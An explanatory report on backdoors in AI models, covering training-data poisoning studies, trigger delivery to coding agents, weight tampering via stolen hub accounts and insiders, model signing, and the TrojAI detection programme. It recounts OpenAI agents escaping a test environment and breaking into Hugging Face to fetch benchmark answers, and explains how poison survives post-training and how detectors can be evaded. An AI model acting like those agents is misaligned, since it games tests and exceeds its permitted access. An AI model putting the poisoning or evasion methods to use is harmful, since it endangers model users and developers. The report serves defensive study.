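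The two studies from 2026 that followed poison from pretraining into post-training found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues taught models to prefer one company to another, for instance Boeing to Airbus. Poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference by about 19 percentage points in their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights. Post-training reduced this to 2.6 points, but smaller models kept more of the effect. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept more. The success rate after all post-training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The last round of post-training hardly changed the largest model's rate, which was 91.3% beforehand.

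A difference in the poison may explain this. Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger and affected answers to ordinary questions, which clean conversations could easily correct. Hu and colleagues' trigger would rarely appear in post-training data, so little there would contradict it. The way Hu and colleagues wrote their poison also mattered. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the malicious command, while others stated the rule as a fact, in what looked like technical manuals or notes on a software change. With the folder-name trigger, the success rate was 92.7% for the factual documents and 3.2% for the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it corrects a false belief.

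A developer can filter web text by searching for conversations laid out like a chatbot's or for long runs of gibberish, but a false statement in a software manual is hard to filter out because it looks like millions of true ones.

### Getting the trigger to the model

For some payloads, the attacker can easily deliver the trigger. If the backdoor makes a public chatbot obey harmful requests, the attacker can type the trigger into the chatbot, which also tests whether the backdoor worked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a website owner who wanted to stop chatbots from using an article could put a trigger for gibberish output on the page.

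Attacking someone else's agent is harder because the attacker has to get the trigger into something the agent reads. Hu and colleagues tested a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker could place on a web page or in a message. They hid the string in text attached to unrelated tasks and ran each task 32 times. In 10.5% of tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command at least once.

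The folder-name trigger avoids this problem. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and it worked equally well on paths the model had never seen in training. An Anthropic employee might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not need to send anything. But other programmers also have folders with that name, because Anthropic's software uses it, and they might expose the backdoor before it reached the intended victim.

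Both tests used requests that the researchers generated, with invented file paths. Neither involved a real user or a real computer that the attacker wanted to reach.

### How far the results stretch to the largest models

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens for efficient training. In that much text, 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents would supply about one token in 26 million, making them 42 times more diluted than in the largest experiment. The attack did not become less effective between 600 million and 13 billion weights, which is a good reason to expect that dilution alone would not stop it, but this is still an extrapolation. Leading developers also tend to add a stage between pretraining and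 post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning.

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main problem is getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one particular page could just make that page longer. It adds that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has published the poison. This is a fair point about gibberish, which a developer can look for, but it is less reassuring about poison in ordinary prose, because the developer would have to recognise a few false statements among trillions of words without knowing the trigger.

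Researchers have tested the access step most realistically, using live domains and real downloads, although they did not serve poisoned files. The filtering tests used real web pages and a real developer's tools, but not the tools of the companies with the most users. Researchers have studied whether models learn backdoors that produce gibberish in models with up to 13 billion weights, and backdoors that produce a harmful command in models with up to 4 billion. In both cases, they put the poisoned documents straight into the dataset. Nobody has published a test that follows a poisoned page from the open web to a deployed model.

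Developers could safely fill much of that gap. Zhang and colleagues propose that they plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, using several different amounts of poisoned data, and check which backdoors still work in the finished model.

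## Could someone tamper with a finished model, from outside or inside?

Yes, and an attacker who can replace a finished model's weights would find it easier than poisoning training data. They don't have to get past data filters or hope that a backdoor survives later training. They can alter and test a copy in private until the backdoor works, then replace the original with it. AISLE's $30 experiment suggests that a simple alteration costs little, so the main obstacle is access. An attacker could take over the account or site that distributes the model, break into the developer's systems, or work for the developer. The developer could also be the attacker. Intruders and insiders have gained much of the access they would need, but nobody has publicly confirmed that any of them used it to plant a backdoor in a model's weights.

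### Stolen accounts and abandoned names

An attacker who can log in as a trusted publisher doesn't need a misspelled name. Publishers' software usually logs in to Hugging Face with an access token, a long password that programmers sometimes leave in public code by mistake. In late 2023, the firm Lasso Security found more than 1,500 working tokens in public code. Some gave write access to the accounts behind well-known models, including Meta's Llama 2.

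Attackers can also exploit the names under which models are published. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Software that still referred to the old publisher's model would then download the attacker's. In another exercise, a researcher opened an unverified organisation account in a company's name. Employees took it for the real one, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change.

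Since June 2026, publishers have been able to upload models to Hugging Face from automated build systems without storing an access token there, according to the company's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This leaves less for an attacker to steal, but someone who controls the build system can still publish through it.

### Flaws in hosting services

Hugging Face and its competitors also run models for customers, often on shared machines, so a customer who uploads a malicious pickle file may be able to run code on the host's computers. Wiz, a cloud security firm, did this at Hugging Face and concluded that a malicious model could have accessed other customers' model data. It also found that a malicious app could have taken over the shared system that builds customers' apps, which might have let an attacker tamper with other customers' software.

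Wiz published its findings on 4 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. Hugging Face said it had fixed the problems, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues*. Wiz claimed only that an attacker could have reached other customers' models, and did not report that anyone had opened or changed one.

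Wiz got further with SAP AI Core, a service that businesses use to train and run models. Its researchers reached customers' private files and the credentials for their cloud accounts, according to Security Affairs' *SAPwned flaws in SAP AI core could expose customers’ data*. They said an attacker could also have contaminated SAP's internal files and spread from there to other customers. Wiz first reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access*, SAP released patches for all five flaws on 15 May, two months before Wiz made the flaws public.

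SAP was the third AI service where Wiz found customers poorly separated from one another, after Hugging Face and Replicate, according to SC Magazine. The researchers thought such services were especially prone to this weakness because running a stranger's model amounts to running a stranger's code. An attacker who could read a private model could prepare a backdoored copy that closely matched the original, but would still need write access to install it.

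### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The deepest known intrusion into a model hub came from OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing its models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents broke out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and broke in to get them.

The agents got in through a dataset, much as Wiz had got in through a model. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and the agents wrote configuration files that made a server reveal its stored passwords and then run their code. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by the security firm Delinea, uses Hugging Face's published timeline to trace what they gained next. They found 136 keys in a single stored object. One of these made them administrators of two clusters of servers within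 a second, and they reached most of the other clusters that accepted the same credential. They also took a key for signing identity tokens, which let them issue themselves valid tokens.

The agents also obtained permission to change a small number of Hugging Face's internal code repositories. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against confusing this permission with a change. Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change, package or container image that had shipped. (A container image is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run.) Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. A later summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, states more firmly that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected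 with the benchmark.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody altered a public model. Hugging Face only had to establish that the files hadn't changed, which it could do from its own records and some of the agents' logs, without searching any weights for a hidden trigger. But it describes the roughly 17,600 actions in its timeline as those it was able to recover, so the record may be incomplete.

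An outside analysis, HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), examined 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories on the site and found evidence of a change to a container image. HiddenLayer could not determine the change's purpose, but Hugging Face's finding that no unauthorised image shipped suggests that it never reached users. The repositories also exposed a cloud credential that worked for several hours. Another attacker watching them could have used it, though HiddenLayer does not report that anyone did.

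The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, from 11 to 13 July. It is unclear whether they could have overwritten the stored weights of a public model, but an attacker with their kind of access might try to tamper with models, for instance by altering the software that converts or delivers them. The agents wanted test answers and made no serious effort to avoid detection. They repeated the same steps and fired one exploit at six servers within minutes, whereas a spy agency with the same access might make one small change and leave.

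OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to researchers cited in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). So account takeover on the largest model hub has already happened, though no altered model is known to have resulted.

### Sabotage from inside a developer

A developer's own systems hold a model's weights before publication. The agents in the July incident also broke into OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, according to the company's technical report. An employee may have similar access without breaking in.

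The best-known accusation against an insider involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media accused an intern of sabotaging colleagues' training runs for about two months. The posts claimed the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a research project and said it had dismissed the intern in August. But it called the reported losses greatly exaggerated and denied any effect on its commercial products or its large language models. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to Chinese media.

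The scale, method and culprit remain disputed. According to the posts, the intern hid code in shared model files, and when colleagues loaded the files, the code ran and disrupted their training at random. ByteDance's statement gave no technical account. The intern reportedly told people in online chats that someone else had exploited the weakness.

If the posts are right about the method, this was ordinary malware in a model file, used to make training fail. A backdoored model, by contrast, has to work well enough that nobody investigates. The case is still evidence that someone junior can interfere with training inside a large AI company. If the sabotage did last two months, it suggests that colleagues can take a long time to tell an attack from bad luck, even when the damage is visible.

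In May 2025, someone inside xAI changed the behaviour of the company's chatbot, Grok, which began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the text instructions given to the model. Users noticed within hours because the behaviour wasn't limited to a narrow trigger.

An insider might need only brief write access to alter finished weights. Mithril made PoisonGPT by changing only one matrix. A company could catch such an edit by recording a checksum at the end of training and comparing it with the checksum of the model it was about to release. This check would miss a backdoor that an employee planted while helping to train the model, whether it was a trigger for insecure code or a secret loyalty to a person or organisation.

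### A dishonest vendor

Real customers can be in the same position as the user in BadNets, who trusted a dishonest developer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, explains that organisations often get models from outside suppliers with little or no view of how they were trained. This is partly why the programme concentrated on checking finished models. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

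No vendor is publicly known to have sold a model with a deliberate secret trigger, but a vendor in another industry has sold products with hidden weaknesses. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. They rigged many of the machines so that they could read the customers' messages. Some customers became suspicious, but the full story came out only in 2020, when journalists obtained internal histories of the operation. The case shows that a vendor can hide a weakness in its products for decades, although running this one took the resources of two governments.

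### What SolarWinds and XZ Utils had to get right

Attackers have placed hidden code in official releases of ordinary software, including Orion, a program SolarWinds sells for managing computer networks, and XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds attack. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the XZ attack.

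| | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control of the system that built the software | The trust of the project's maintainer, who gave the attacker a share of control |
| Preparation before release | At least six months, to March 2020 | More than two years, to February 2024 |
| Time from release to discovery | About nine months | About five weeks |
| How it came to light | A victim investigated an unfamiliar phone on an employee's account | An engineer investigated slow remote logins |
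| Known reach | Up to 18,000 customers received the update; the attackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine US agencies | Mostly test versions of Linux; no known victims |

The XZ attack resembles a weight-level backdoor in two ways. The hidden code responded only to someone who had a particular secret key, so ordinary testing would never have triggered it. The attacker also hid most of the code in compressed files that looked like test data, which programmers had no reason to read, and nearly everything important in a model is likewise in a file that nobody can read.

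Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the XZ backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Altering a model's weights would probably not cause a similar delay, because the model would still do the same number of calculations for each word. The altered model might be slightly less accurate, as BadNets was on speed-limit signs, but users are accustomed to small differences between versions of a model.

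The SolarWinds case is more hopeful. The security firm FireEye discovered that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, traced the intrusion to Orion, and decompiled the program to find the malicious code. An investigation of a backdoored model could begin the same way if the payload was a harmful command, because the command would leave traces on the victim's computer. Those traces might lead the investigator to the model, but they could not decompile its weights to find the cause. They would have to rerun the model on the recorded inputs, removing parts of those inputs until the harmful output stopped. The investigation might fail much earlier if the victim had kept no inputs or the payload was a subtle flaw in some code.

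Comparing files could help in some cases. Once people suspected XZ, they could see that its release archive contained a build script missing from the public code. A user who has a trusted earlier copy of a model can also compare the weights. Software developers can go further by recompiling the source code and checking that they get the same program. But retraining a large model could cost millions of dollars, and the weights would usually differ anyway because small variations in the order of GPU calculations add up. An outsider therefore has no cheap way to confirm that published weights came from the data and code the developer describes.

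### What a signature can prove

Users can check a downloaded model for tampering by computing its SHA-256 checksum, a number with 256 binary digits, and comparing it with the published one. Changing even a single weight would almost certainly change the checksum, since the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. But an attacker who controls the website can replace both the model and the checksum printed beside it.

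A digital signature addresses this problem. The publisher uses a private key, sk, to compute

s = Sign(sk, H(W)),

and anyone with the matching public key can check that s belongs to that exact file. An attacker who took over the hosting service could replace W but could not produce a valid s without the private key. The same would be true of someone who had stolen the publisher's password, as long as the signing key was stored elsewhere. For this to protect users, they have to check the signature and already know which key belongs to the publisher.

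A provenance record adds a signed account of how the file was made, such as the code, datasets and computers used. It is more trustworthy if the build system writes it than if an employee fills it in. The record can help an investigator find where a backdoor entered and makes some lies harder to maintain, but it can't show that the listed data was free of poison.

A valid signature doesn't protect a user from a dishonest publisher, or from an honest one whose model someone altered before signing. SolarWinds signed the malicious Orion update with its own certificate, because the attackers had inserted their code before that step. The attacker in the XZ case signed the malicious releases as one of the project's legitimate maintainers. Checking either signature would have correctly confirmed that the release was official.

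The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, with help from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, and NVIDIA began signing models in its own catalogue that spring. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one of several layers of defence. There seems to be no public count of how many models are signed in 2026, but Hugging Face does not require signatures, so a typical download probably has no signature from its publisher. Checksums are much more common. Hugging Face records one for every large file, and users can set their software to download a fixed version instead of the latest one.

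Even a developer's signature may not protect people who run models at home. They often download a compressed GGUF version made by a third party. Compression changes nearly every number in the file, so the signature on the original doesn't cover the copy, and users also have to trust whoever converted it.

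## What did the US government's TrojAI program find?

A valid signature shows who released a model, but a buyer who doesn't trust the publisher has to examine the model itself. TrojAI, IARPA's backdoor research programme for the US intelligence services, spent several years studying how to do this. Its teams built detectors that separated backdoored models from clean ones very well in many tests. The detectors often did worse on models unlike those they had trained on, and no team could guarantee that it had removed a backdoor completely. The programme also tried its methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack.

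### Why an intelligence agency paid for it

IARPA presented the programme to possible applicants on 26 February 2019, and work began in 2020. According to IARPA, the programme was originally planned to last two years. In 2022 the agency added a second phase to cover more kinds of AI and to remove backdoors as well as detect them. The chip designer Arm, the research companies Peraton and SRI International, and the International Computer Science Institute led the final research teams. NIST, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and two other institutions tested their work.

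IARPA publicly justified the programme by pointing to opportunities for attack, not to any known attack. Its programme web page, *TrojAI*, cites public datasets too large to monitor and developers' habit of adapting models that others have published. An agency that uses such a model therefore depends on the security of everyone who contributed to it.

In Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, research engineer Kiran Karra predicts that the AI supply chain "will probably always have holes", because the best models are so expensive to train that users often buy them from others. One of Karra's colleagues had backdoored a copy of a popular vision model within hours, making it classify people who wore the trigger as teddy bears. The laboratory had no way to detect the change at the time.

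TrojAI concentrated on detecting such changes in finished models and did little work on finding poisoned training data.

### How the tests worked

The evaluators trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. They began with image classifiers and went on to language models, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors. In each round, they published some labelled models for the teams to learn from and kept others secret. Each team submitted software to estimate the probability that a model had a backdoor. NIST ran it on the secret models with no network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

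This arrangement stopped the researchers from studying the test models by hand. But teams could submit again roughly every 12 hours and might gradually have tuned a detector to the secret test, so the evaluators kept another secret set to check for this.

The early triggers were coloured shapes on pictures of traffic signs. Later ones included photo filters that changed a whole image, and shapes that worked only on one type of sign or in one position. One backdoored object detector failed to detect a zebra with a patch on it but detected the other zebras in the picture. Some language models answered a question correctly and then advertised an invented product.

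TrojAI eventually adopted ROC-AUC as its main score. It is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one:

ROC-AUC = P(score of backdoored model > score of clean model).

A detector can rank models fairly well and still give very inaccurate probabilities. In the August 2020 image round, one team's detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and a detector that assigned every model a 50% probability of being backdoored would have scored a better 0.69. Someone with a single model to check can't rank it against others, so they have to know what score should cause alarm.

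### Weight analysis

One family of detectors never runs the suspect model. It looks for statistical traces that a backdoor has left in the weights, usually in four steps:

1. Collect many models for a similar task, some clean and some backdoored.
2. Summarise each model's weights with numbers such as the average, the spread and the largest values in each layer.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
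4. Calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

A simpler method, from a team at the University of California, San Diego, shows why there might be a trace to find. Suppose that a trigger makes an image classifier assign any picture to class t. The last layer of the network has one row of weights for each class. The row for t has to respond to pictures of every kind, as long as the trigger is present, so it tends to build up extra positive weight. If r is the sum of the weights in a row, the team can test for an outlier with

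Q = (largest r − second-largest r) / (largest r − smallest r).

A value close to 1 means that one class stands far apart from the rest. The method suits triggers that work on every class and networks whose last layer receives no negative inputs.

Comparing two models weight by weight is hard because a network can do the same thing with its neurons in a different order. One team dealt with this by sorting the weights in each layer by size. On a set of models that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87.

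Weight analysis is fast once the classifier exists. In one round, which used malware detectors, a team checked all the models in about 12 minutes. But Reese and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A large network has many weights that its main task hardly needs, so a backdoor can spread across them in changes too small to stand out. The researchers caution that the larger models also differed in design, which could explain part of the decline.

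A more basic problem for a real buyer is that the classifier needs examples of backdoored models similar to the suspect one, and the buyer doesn't know what kind of backdoor to put in them. The classifier also gives only a probability, not a trigger that anyone else could test, so its result falls well short of proof.

### Trigger inversion

The other family searches for an input that sets the backdoor off. For an image classifier, the search works roughly as follows:

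1. Take some clean pictures and choose a class, t, that the attacker might have wanted.
2. Add a random pattern to the pictures and measure how far the model is from answering t.
3. Calculate which small changes to the pattern would bring the answer closer to t, make them, and repeat.
4. Do the same for the other classes, then look for a class that needs an unusually small pattern.

In symbols, if x is a clean picture, p a pattern and m a mask that determines where the pattern covers the picture, the altered picture is

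x′ = (1 − m)x + mp.

The search looks for the m and p that minimise

L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|,

where f is the model, L measures how far its answer is from t, and λ|m| penalises a large mask. Without the penalty, the search could simply cover a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign.

The number of searches grows quickly with the number of classes. If a trigger affects only one class and changes it to one other, a model with 10 classes has 90 possible pairs and a model with 100 has 9,900. Object detectors require even more searches because a single picture contains many places where an object might be. In one object-detection round, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, although the rules allowed 10 minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising pairs and locations early.

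Text poses a different problem because words can't be adjusted gradually the way a pixel's color can. PICCOLO, a detector from the same group, replaces each unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The search can adjust these probabilities gradually until a few likely trigger words emerge.

A recovered trigger is better evidence than an odd statistic because an investigator can test it on the model, but it may still be hard to interpret. In a 2024 contest, researchers recovered triggers from an image classifier and asked 100 people to match each one to one of eight descriptions. With one method, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture.

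### How well the detectors scored

The table shows some of the best scores Reese and colleagues report for each approach. The round names describe what the tested models did.

| Round | Secret test models | ROC-AUC, weight analysis | ROC-AUC, trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
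| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Neither approach won every time. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models became larger, but they use the term broadly. The method that scored 1.00 on game-playing agents measured how strongly an agent reacted to each part of its input, and did not reconstruct a trigger.

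The scores show that backdoors in many kinds of model leave detectable traces. But they come from a contest in which about half the models had backdoors and the teams had seen labelled examples from the same round. On a public hub, backdoored models are presumably rare and nobody supplies labelled examples.

### Perfect scores on language models

In the April 2024 round, four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on language models. This result seems to conflict with the final report's summary, which says large language models "Represent a Security Crisis" and make traditional detection methods obsolete.

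The round had only 12 secret test models. If six were clean, a detector that cleared all six could still wrongly flag up to about 39% of clean models in the long run. The round was also easier than the score suggests, because the models had memorised the fixed triggers and responses that the evaluators taught them. For example, a model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would tend to supply the last two words after seeing only "mercury".

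BAIT, the Purdue group's winning detector, exploits this kind of memorisation. It looks for the attacker's response rather than the trigger. It tries each word or part of a word in the vocabulary as the possible start of that response, after a number of ordinary prompts. If the model keeps continuing with the same words at very high probability, whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor. The method also worked on models outside the contest, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 125 models. But it relies on the response being fixed, so it would probably struggle with a backdoor that wrote a different security flaw into each program.

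The evaluators then tested the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. NIST had excluded these models from the original round, which required a model to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did about as well as guessing.

In an earlier experiment on models that answer questions about a text, however, detectors did almost as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The detectors' failure on language models still matters, because an attacker who gets many attempts, as in Hu and colleagues' tests of agents, may need an unreliable backdoor to work only once.

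The tests did not cover newer systems. Reese and colleagues list agents, advanced reasoning models and models with more than about seven billion weights among the areas that need further work. The largest model the evaluators built had nine billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Jane Street's large models.

### Detectors that learned the test

A detector can do well by learning the habits of the people who made the test. To measure this, the evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds in 2020 and 2021 on the models from the other two. Several detectors from the December 2020 round did well on their own round, but none did well on the February 2021 models. All these models classified images of the same general kind, so a user with a different kind of model should expect a larger drop in performance.

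The teams did improve, and by February 2021 one had submitted detectors that did well on the models from that round and from August 2020, and reasonably well on those from the round between. The evaluators also found that detectors usually did better on the public training models than on the secret ones, but no better on the main secret set than on the reserve. The teams had overfitted to the examples they received, but had not gained much from repeated attempts at the test.

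Later analysis showed that many detectors still worked when a model's architecture or the source of its data changed, but were extremely sensitive to details such as how long the developer had trained the model, how fast the training had adjusted its weights, and what the trigger looked like. An attacker chooses these details and has no reason to copy NIST's choices.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to defeat a known detector. TrojAI researchers demonstrated this with GRASP, a way of training a backdoor so that the gradual search used in trigger inversion does not find its trigger. The programme tested few attacks this advanced, so its scores mostly measure how well detectors catch attackers who aren't trying to evade them.

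### Natural trojans

Some of the false alarms pointed to real weaknesses. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and anyone who discovers this can fool the model by changing the background. Reese and colleagues call a weakness that nobody planted a natural trojan.

They looked for possible cases among clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean test models. In one round of language classifiers, 36 of the 252 clean models were misjudged this way, and half of those were trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews. In some rounds, the misjudged models had also received more training to resist deliberately misleading inputs, a common safety measure. These patterns don't prove that every misjudged model had an exploitable weakness, since some datasets may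 have confused the detectors.

In another test, the evaluators used a model that identifies buildings in satellite images. Its error rate on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. than at other times. Someone who wanted to hide a facility might be able to exploit a difference like this without tampering with the model.

The evaluators searched traffic-sign models for small patches that would cause consistent mistakes, to see whether natural trojans could be as strong as planted ones. They found patches that worked on clean models, but none of the same kind as that round's triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. In backdoored models, the search often found the planted trigger or a patch that looked much like it.

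A trigger's strength may therefore help an investigator tell a deliberate backdoor from an accidental one, but only if the attacker wanted it to work reliably. A planted trigger that worked 40% of the time could look just like a natural weakness. Vassilev and colleagues note the same difficulty in their taxonomy, also from NIST.

### Why removal is harder to trust

The second phase of TrojAI looked for ways to keep using suspicious models, because discarding them all would be expensive and many would turn out to have no backdoor. Some methods reject or clean suspicious inputs before the model processes them, while others change the model's weights.

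One method of changing the weights, called SEAM, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, which damages both its normal ability and the backdoor. It then restores the normal ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples. These examples don't contain the trigger, so they shouldn't restore the backdoor.

Another method, distillation, trains a smaller model to imitate the suspect one. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, described it as fairly reliable for removing some triggers.

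A repair is useless if it also ruins the model, so TrojAI combined the two effects in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (A − A′)/A × C′/C.

A and A′ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C and C′ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

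The best methods did well on images, where one that corrected the model's internal calculations scored at least 0.94. On language models, the top score on a late-2024 leaderboard was 0.52, and the backdoors still worked about 66% of the time on average.

Even 0.52 is less impressive than it looks, because the test included clean models, which the formula scores as if a backdoor had been fully removed. A program that changed nothing would score about 0.5 if half the models were clean. The example program that NIST gave the teams as a template scored 0.45.

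The evaluators could measure A′ because they knew the trigger. A user who doesn't know it can't check whether a repair worked, even if the repair method scored high in the evaluation. Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

### A "real" threat that nobody has seen in the wild

The final report's summary has a section headed "The Threat is Real and Strategic". A later chapter says that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and warns readers not to treat this as a guarantee of safety.

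The two statements are compatible, because "real" in the summary means that an attack is possible and could do serious damage. The summary gives three reasons for concern, which are that people can sabotage AI models, that governments and companies are starting to rely on them, and that their supply chains are open to tampering. TrojAI's thousands of backdoored models are strong evidence for the first. None of the three means that an attacker has actually sabotaged a model, though someone who read only the heading could easily think so.

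The real incidents that Reese and colleagues describe don't change this. The false reports to Gmail's spam filter, malware in model files, flaws that Wiz found in hosting services and alleged sabotage at ByteDance show that attackers or insiders can reach AI systems, but none involved a hostile weight-level backdoor. The tampered model that Reese and colleagues cite as an example from a public site is PoisonGPT, which its makers released as a demonstration.

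The program also looked for attacks directly by running its detection methods on models from public repositories. Reese and colleagues write that these experiments "have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems to date". This is some evidence against a large campaign that used simple backdoors, but much weaker evidence against a single backdoored model with few downloads, which would not count as a coordinated attack on a widely deployed system.

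How much the search proves also depends on how many models were tested, which the threat assessment does not report. Suppose one public model in 10,000 had a backdoor and the researchers checked 1,000. There would be only about a 10% chance that their sample included any backdoored models. If their detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, it would also raise about 50 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one without knowing what the trigger might be.

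Reese and colleagues predict that attackers' incentives will increase as AI spreads into critical infrastructure, finance and defence. They cite the growing value of the targets, including nearly $200 billion a year in AI investment. That makes attacks on AI more likely in general, but it doesn't show that attackers will choose backdoors.

Reese was more optimistic about defence while the programme was still running. In February 2024 he told IARPA that backdoors were "an increasingly realistic threat" but that the teams were showing the problem could be solved. He later told SIGNAL Media that he hoped an independent body would certify AI models before the government bought them, much as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical products. He also hoped for antivirus software that could protect models already in use.

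The final report likewise recommends specialist testers or a certification body, along with monitoring after deployment. MITRE's grade for poisoned weights, "Demonstrated", fits the same evidence and is less likely to mislead than "real". Reese and colleagues say other programmes at IARPA and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, are looking to continue the work, but they don't name the programmes there.

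## Why has no backdoor attack been publicly confirmed, and would we know?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker released a weight-level backdoor or used one against a victim. The latest news is of demonstrations by Microsoft researchers. In November, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how attackers could hijack coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on Lazarus, a way to add a backdoor to an agent's model without retraining it.

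The lack of a confirmed case has four possible explanations. Attackers may not have tried, or they may have succeeded without anyone noticing. Someone may have found a backdoor and kept it secret. Or someone may have found suspicious behaviour but been unable to show that it was deliberate. More than one could be true.

### Perhaps nobody has done it

The simplest explanation is that there have been few or no attacks. TrojAI's search of public models found no coordinated attack, which is some evidence for this, but a search that finds nothing can still have missed many backdoored models.

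As an illustration, suppose that researchers choose 1,000 models at random from a hub and run a detector that catches half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm. They find nothing. If a share p of the hub's models have backdoors, the chance of this result is

(1 − 0.5p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the researchers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of the models have backdoors. A hub with 3.27 million models, the number Düzgün scanned on Hugging Face, could still have more than 19,000 backdoored ones. To rule out a rate as low as 1.5 per million, the rate Düzgün found for malicious templates and hidden programs, the researchers would have to check almost the whole hub.

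The upper limit also depends on the detector catching 50% of the backdoors that real attackers would build. If it caught only 5% of those, the limit would rise to about 6%.

An attacker would have many places to hide a backdoored model. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Comparing one with the original would reveal the altered weights, but users already expect the weights to differ.

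### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a method for finding backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned training data, with the trigger in them.
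2. Look for strings of text that keep recurring in the output.
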